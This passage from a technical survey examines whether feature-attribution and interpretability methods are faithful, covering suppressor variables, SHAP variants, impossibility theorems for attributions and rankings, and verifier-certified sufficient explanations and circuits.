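The distinction matters when people act on an attribution. A hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex because sex predicted job performance in the training data, or because it helps correct a test score that differs between men and women for reasons unrelated to the job. The attribution alone can't show which reason applies. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks. A network may learn to subtract a watermark from the pixels it covers, so a heat map could highlight the watermark even though the network isn't using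 it as a shortcut.

### The case for formal notions of correctness

Haufe and colleagues conclude that before researchers design a method, they should find out what users need to know and state it as a formal requirement. They should then analyse and test each method against that requirement. LIME came without a definition of which features it would be correct to highlight, so in effect a feature counted as important if the algorithm highlighted it.

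Different users would need different definitions. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know about x2, because the model gets worse without it. A scientist looking for causes of y needs a method that leaves x2 out. One such method, Pattern, relates the output of a linear model to each feature separately. Here the output is y, which is correlated with x1 but not with x2, so Pattern gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. These scores would help the scientist, but they are a poor description of a model that calculates x1 − x2.

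Moshkovitz and colleagues also want definitions to come first. They consider the objection that deep learning advanced by trial and error long before there was much theory, and reply that its researchers could see progress in their models' accuracy, while research on explanations has no such clear signal.

A stronger objection to Haufe and colleagues is that faithfulness concerns only the model. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), a faithful explanation correctly reports what the model computes. Whether the model's outputs are good evidence about the world is a separate question, which depends on how accurate its predictions have been. On this view, an explanation that credits x2 is correct, and the mistake is to conclude from the model's use of x2 that x2 tells us about y.

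Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but argue that this is not enough for what people want to do with the explanations. Their condition is best understood as a requirement for a different claim, not as a correction to faithfulness. It is also unclear how often the difference matters. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate.

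#### Two versions of SHAP

The same disagreement exists within SHAP. To calculate a Shapley value, a program has to estimate what the model would output if it knew only some of the features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling in the rest. The interventional version ignores the known features when choosing the missing values, while the observational version chooses values that are likely given the known features.

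A linear model was trained on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). The observational version gave BMI some of the credit anyway, because BMI is correlated with features the model did receive. The interventional version gave it none, which is the faithful answer.

To compare observational and interventional Shapley values on a scientific question, Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a linear model that tends to pick only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40. They conclude that the choice depends on the application, but that being true to the model, as interventional values are, is best for most uses of explanations.

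Neither version gives the suppressor, x2, a score of 0. Suppose y and d are normally distributed around 0 with equal variance, and the inputs are again 4 and 3. The interventional values are 4 for x1 and −3 for x2. For the observational version, the best guess for y is 2 if only x1 is known and 0 if only x2 is known. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. The observational version can therefore credit a feature that the model never received and still fail Haufe and colleagues' condition.

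### Why an explanation can't match the model everywhere

Even with an agreed definition, an explanation is much shorter than the model it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg claim that every explanation will differ from the model's reasoning on some input. They support this with the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two must share a hole.

With ten yes-or-no features, for example, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models that answer yes or no. An explanation that lists the features a model uses can take only 1,024 forms, so vast numbers of different models must share the same explanation.

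However, a list such as "the model uses x1 and x4" can be true of every model that shares it. The pigeonhole argument is strongest against explanations that are supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour on every input, such as a small decision tree that stands in for a network. A weaker explanation is easier to prove but less informative. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that an explanation can be faithful and still too coarse to give any useful insight.

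Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation method, so they prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. It might also be faithful for only some of a model's inputs, in which case people could rely on it for those inputs alone. They want to be able to say when a method is faithful enough to be useful, but they left the exact definition as a challenge for other researchers.

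Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition requires an attribution to predict the effect of a change to within a chosen tolerance. If an attribution method meets this condition on all of 1,000 randomly chosen film reviews, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such reviews. This doesn't prove that the explanation of any particular review is faithful, and the estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of text.

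### Models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can't reliably show whether raising a feature will raise the model's output. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline, which may contain several inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

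A model with one feature t is enough to show the problem. Consider

f(t) = t

g(t) = t − sin(2πt)

with a baseline of 0 and an input of t = 1. With only one feature, a complete method has to give it the whole change in output. That is f(1) − f(0) = 1 for the first model and g(1) − g(0) = 1 for the second. But raising t from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to about 0.51.

Someone who sees only the attribution of 1 can't tell whether f or g produced it. If they conclude that the output would rise, they are right about f and wrong about g. Whatever rule they follow, their chances of being right about f and about g add up to 1, so no rule can beat the 50% chance from random guessing on both models.

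Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any two kinds of behaviour that a user might want to tell apart, such as responding to a watermark and ignoring it. They show that for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. The proof requires the class of models to include functions that behave as chosen near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image usually does.

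#### How much this matters for ordinary models

The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and trained networks may rarely behave like g. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case, using the models a·tⁿ − t with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that for at least a quarter of these models, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at t = 1.

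That is correct when the baseline values average zero. For n = 2 and such a baseline with an average square of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which covers about 30% of the models. But the stated condition, that the average of tⁿ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1, also allows a baseline fixed at 0.8. With that baseline, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the baseline.

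Their experiments are better evidence about real networks. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They found the correct answers by running the network on copies of each input in which the feature varied by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but for single pixels in images, no method did much better than guessing.

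The gradient is reliable for small enough changes to an input, because it measures how the output responds to them. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant can enter several higher incomes and see what the model returns.

The attribution of 1 is still correct for both f and g as the total change in output between the baseline and the input. A credit notice explains how far an applicant falls short of a reference, so its user may want exactly that total divided among the features. But the theorem rules out using the attribution to predict the effect of a small change.

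### One ranking for many models

Retraining raises a different problem, because two models with the same accuracy may rely on different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May by three independent researchers, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. They define these terms as follows:

- Faithful: if one feature has a higher attribution than another in a given model, the ranking places it higher.
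- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model, however often someone retrains it.
- Complete: for every two features, the ranking places one above the other, with no ties. This is unrelated to the requirement that attributions add up to a total.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, there are two models whose attributions put those features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose income has the higher attribution in model A and the debt-to-income ratio has the higher attribution in model B. A complete ranking must place one of them first, say income. To be stable, the ranking must also place income first for model B, but to be faithful to model B, it must place the debt-to-income ratio first. A ranking therefore cannot be complete, stable and faithful at once.

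Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumption holds for most standard training methods when the features play symmetrical roles, though they call one step of the argument informal. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them.

They also checked their work in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Lean version contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, but the main theorem uses none of those axioms and requires only the Rashomon property. Translating the work into Lean exposed two logical inconsistencies they had missed when checking it informally.

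Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real models. One verified result concerns gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. If two features have a correlation of ρ, the favoured one should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, or 5.26 times as much when ρ = 0.9. Caraker and colleagues measured how often trained models used each feature and found ratios of only 1.30 to 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

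The proposed solution is to give up completeness. A procedure called DASH trains several models separately, averages the size of each feature's SHAP values, and reports a tie when two averages are too close to separate. The recommended minimum is 25 models. If income gets 0.6 and the debt ratio 0.2 in half of the models, and the reverse in the other half, both average 0.4 and DASH reports a tie.

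That tie describes what models of this kind tend to use, but it is wrong about every model in the example. A lender uses one particular model to refuse an applicant, and the theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking for that model. Retraining may change the ranking, but it may also change which features the model relies on. The definition of "faithful" also takes the attributions as given, so the theorem has no bearing on whether they describe the model correctly.

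### What researchers can prove

Several narrower claims do have proofs. Each covers a particular set of inputs and leaves something open:

| Claim | Inputs covered | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A method satisfies an axiom, such as attributions adding up to the change from the baseline | Every input to every model that meets the axiom's conditions | Whether the individual scores answer the user's question |
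| A network relies on a planted feature | The altered data on average, allowing for a lucky test result | What decided any single answer, and what happens on natural data |
| A set of features is enough to fix the predicted class | Every input in a chosen region around one example | Whether the model also used other features |
| A circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network | Every input, or every replacement signal, in a chosen range | Whether the network reaches its output in the same way |

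The last two kinds of proof depend on a verifier, a program that takes a network and a claim about its outputs, then tries either to find an input for which the claim is false or to prove that there is none.

#### Features that are certainly enough

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of features S as sufficient for an input x if the predicted class stays the same when S keeps its values and the other features change in any way within a distance ε of x. This is much stronger than the sufficiency measure in *ERASER*, which runs the model once with the other words deleted. It also needs no baseline, although someone still has to choose ε.

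In one example, a small network receives the input (0, 1, 1) and gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. To test whether the second and third features are sufficient, the verifier fixes both at 1 and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could have. The score for class 1 stays between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55, so the network predicts class 2 whatever the value of the first feature.

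To find a small sufficient set, the program starts with every feature fixed and tries to release them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the features still fixed are sufficient, the released feature stays free. At the end, releasing any one of the fixed features would break the guarantee.

This takes one query per feature, or 784 for an MNIST digit of 28 × 28 pixels. Each query is an NP-complete problem, so every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network that outputs ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's outputs. Features sufficient for the smaller network are also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network gives no proof, the program repeats the check with a larger one.

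Bassan and colleagues report that this produced smaller explanations in less time than earlier methods based on verifiers. The faster methods they compared it with, which have no such guarantee, usually selected features that were not sufficient. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) speeds up the search further by reusing work from earlier queries. It reports finding counterfactuals (here, changed inputs that alter the prediction) for networks with hundreds of thousands of activations.

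The guarantee gives some protection against false positives. If a feature has no effect on the output anywhere in the region, the program can always release it, so it won't appear in the final explanation.

But the final set can misdescribe what the model used. For example, a program might compute max(x1, x2) and read x2 only if x1 is 0. For the input (1, 1), either feature alone is sufficient, so the search keeps whichever one it tries to release last. If that is x2, the proven explanation contains only x2, which the program never read for this input.

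The result also depends on the choice of region. If ε allows each pixel of a cancer scan to change only slightly in brightness, the region contains no image with the timestamp erased. The verifier could then certify a set of pixels that leaves out the timestamp, even if erasing it would reverse the diagnosis. A region large enough to include scans with the timestamp erased would also include images that no X-ray machine could produce, and the proof would have to cover those too. This conflicts with Madsen and colleagues' validity condition, because the network's training didn't prepare it for such images.

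#### Circuits with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (February 2026), Hadad, Katz and Bassan use verifiers to search for circuits. They place a copy of the proposed circuit beside the full network and ask the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ.

They offer two main guarantees. An input-robust circuit matches the network on every input within a small distance of the chosen examples when everything outside the circuit is replaced with fixed values such as zeros. A patching-robust circuit matches the network on the chosen examples for any values of the outside components that the network could produce on some input in a chosen region. The patching guarantee partly answers the objection that a circuit's score depends on an arbitrary choice of ablation.

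The search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal if the circuit still passes. Hadad and colleagues compared a version that uses the verifier with one that only checks sampled inputs. They ran each version 100 times on each of four image datasets. GTSRB contains traffic signs, and TaxiNet contains images for guiding aircraft on the ground. The table gives averages for input-robust circuits, with the share of sampled circuits that met the guarantee over the whole region:

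| Dataset | Sampling: time | Sampling: components | Sampling: met the guarantee | Verifier: time | Verifier: components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

Every circuit found with the verifier met the guarantee, and these circuits were only slightly larger. The main drawback was speed, since each circuit took about 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with a fraction of a second. Patching-robust circuits took about 90 minutes on that dataset. Circuits that Hadad and colleagues found using zero or mean ablation met the patching guarantee in only 33% to 63% of cases.

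The method has so far handled only modest networks. Hadad and colleagues used only image models of the kind that appear in an annual competition for verifiers, including a ResNet for CIFAR-10. The circuits they certified averaged between about 5 and 66 components, where a component is a single neuron for MNIST and a whole convolutional filter for the other datasets. They acknowledge that verifiers are still too limited for state-of-the-art models.

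They also show that a small circuit isn't necessarily the only one. In their example, a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and six components. It combines the components with XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 XOR x2 |
| v6 | 0 |

The duplicates cancel out, so the network always returns x2. Removing components one at a time can stop too early. For example, the circuit {v1, v2, v3} also returns x2. It fails if v2 or v3 is removed alone, but still works if both are removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen when a circuit must meet both guarantees over suitably matched regions, because adding components then never breaks a working circuit.

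Two different circuits can both be correct even when neither has a part that could be removed. The circuit {v1} returns x2 directly. The circuit {v2, v4} calculates x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2), which also equals x2. Both match the network on all four possible inputs, but only the second uses x1, and it does so at every step. A proof that a circuit always gives the right output therefore can't show which features the network used.
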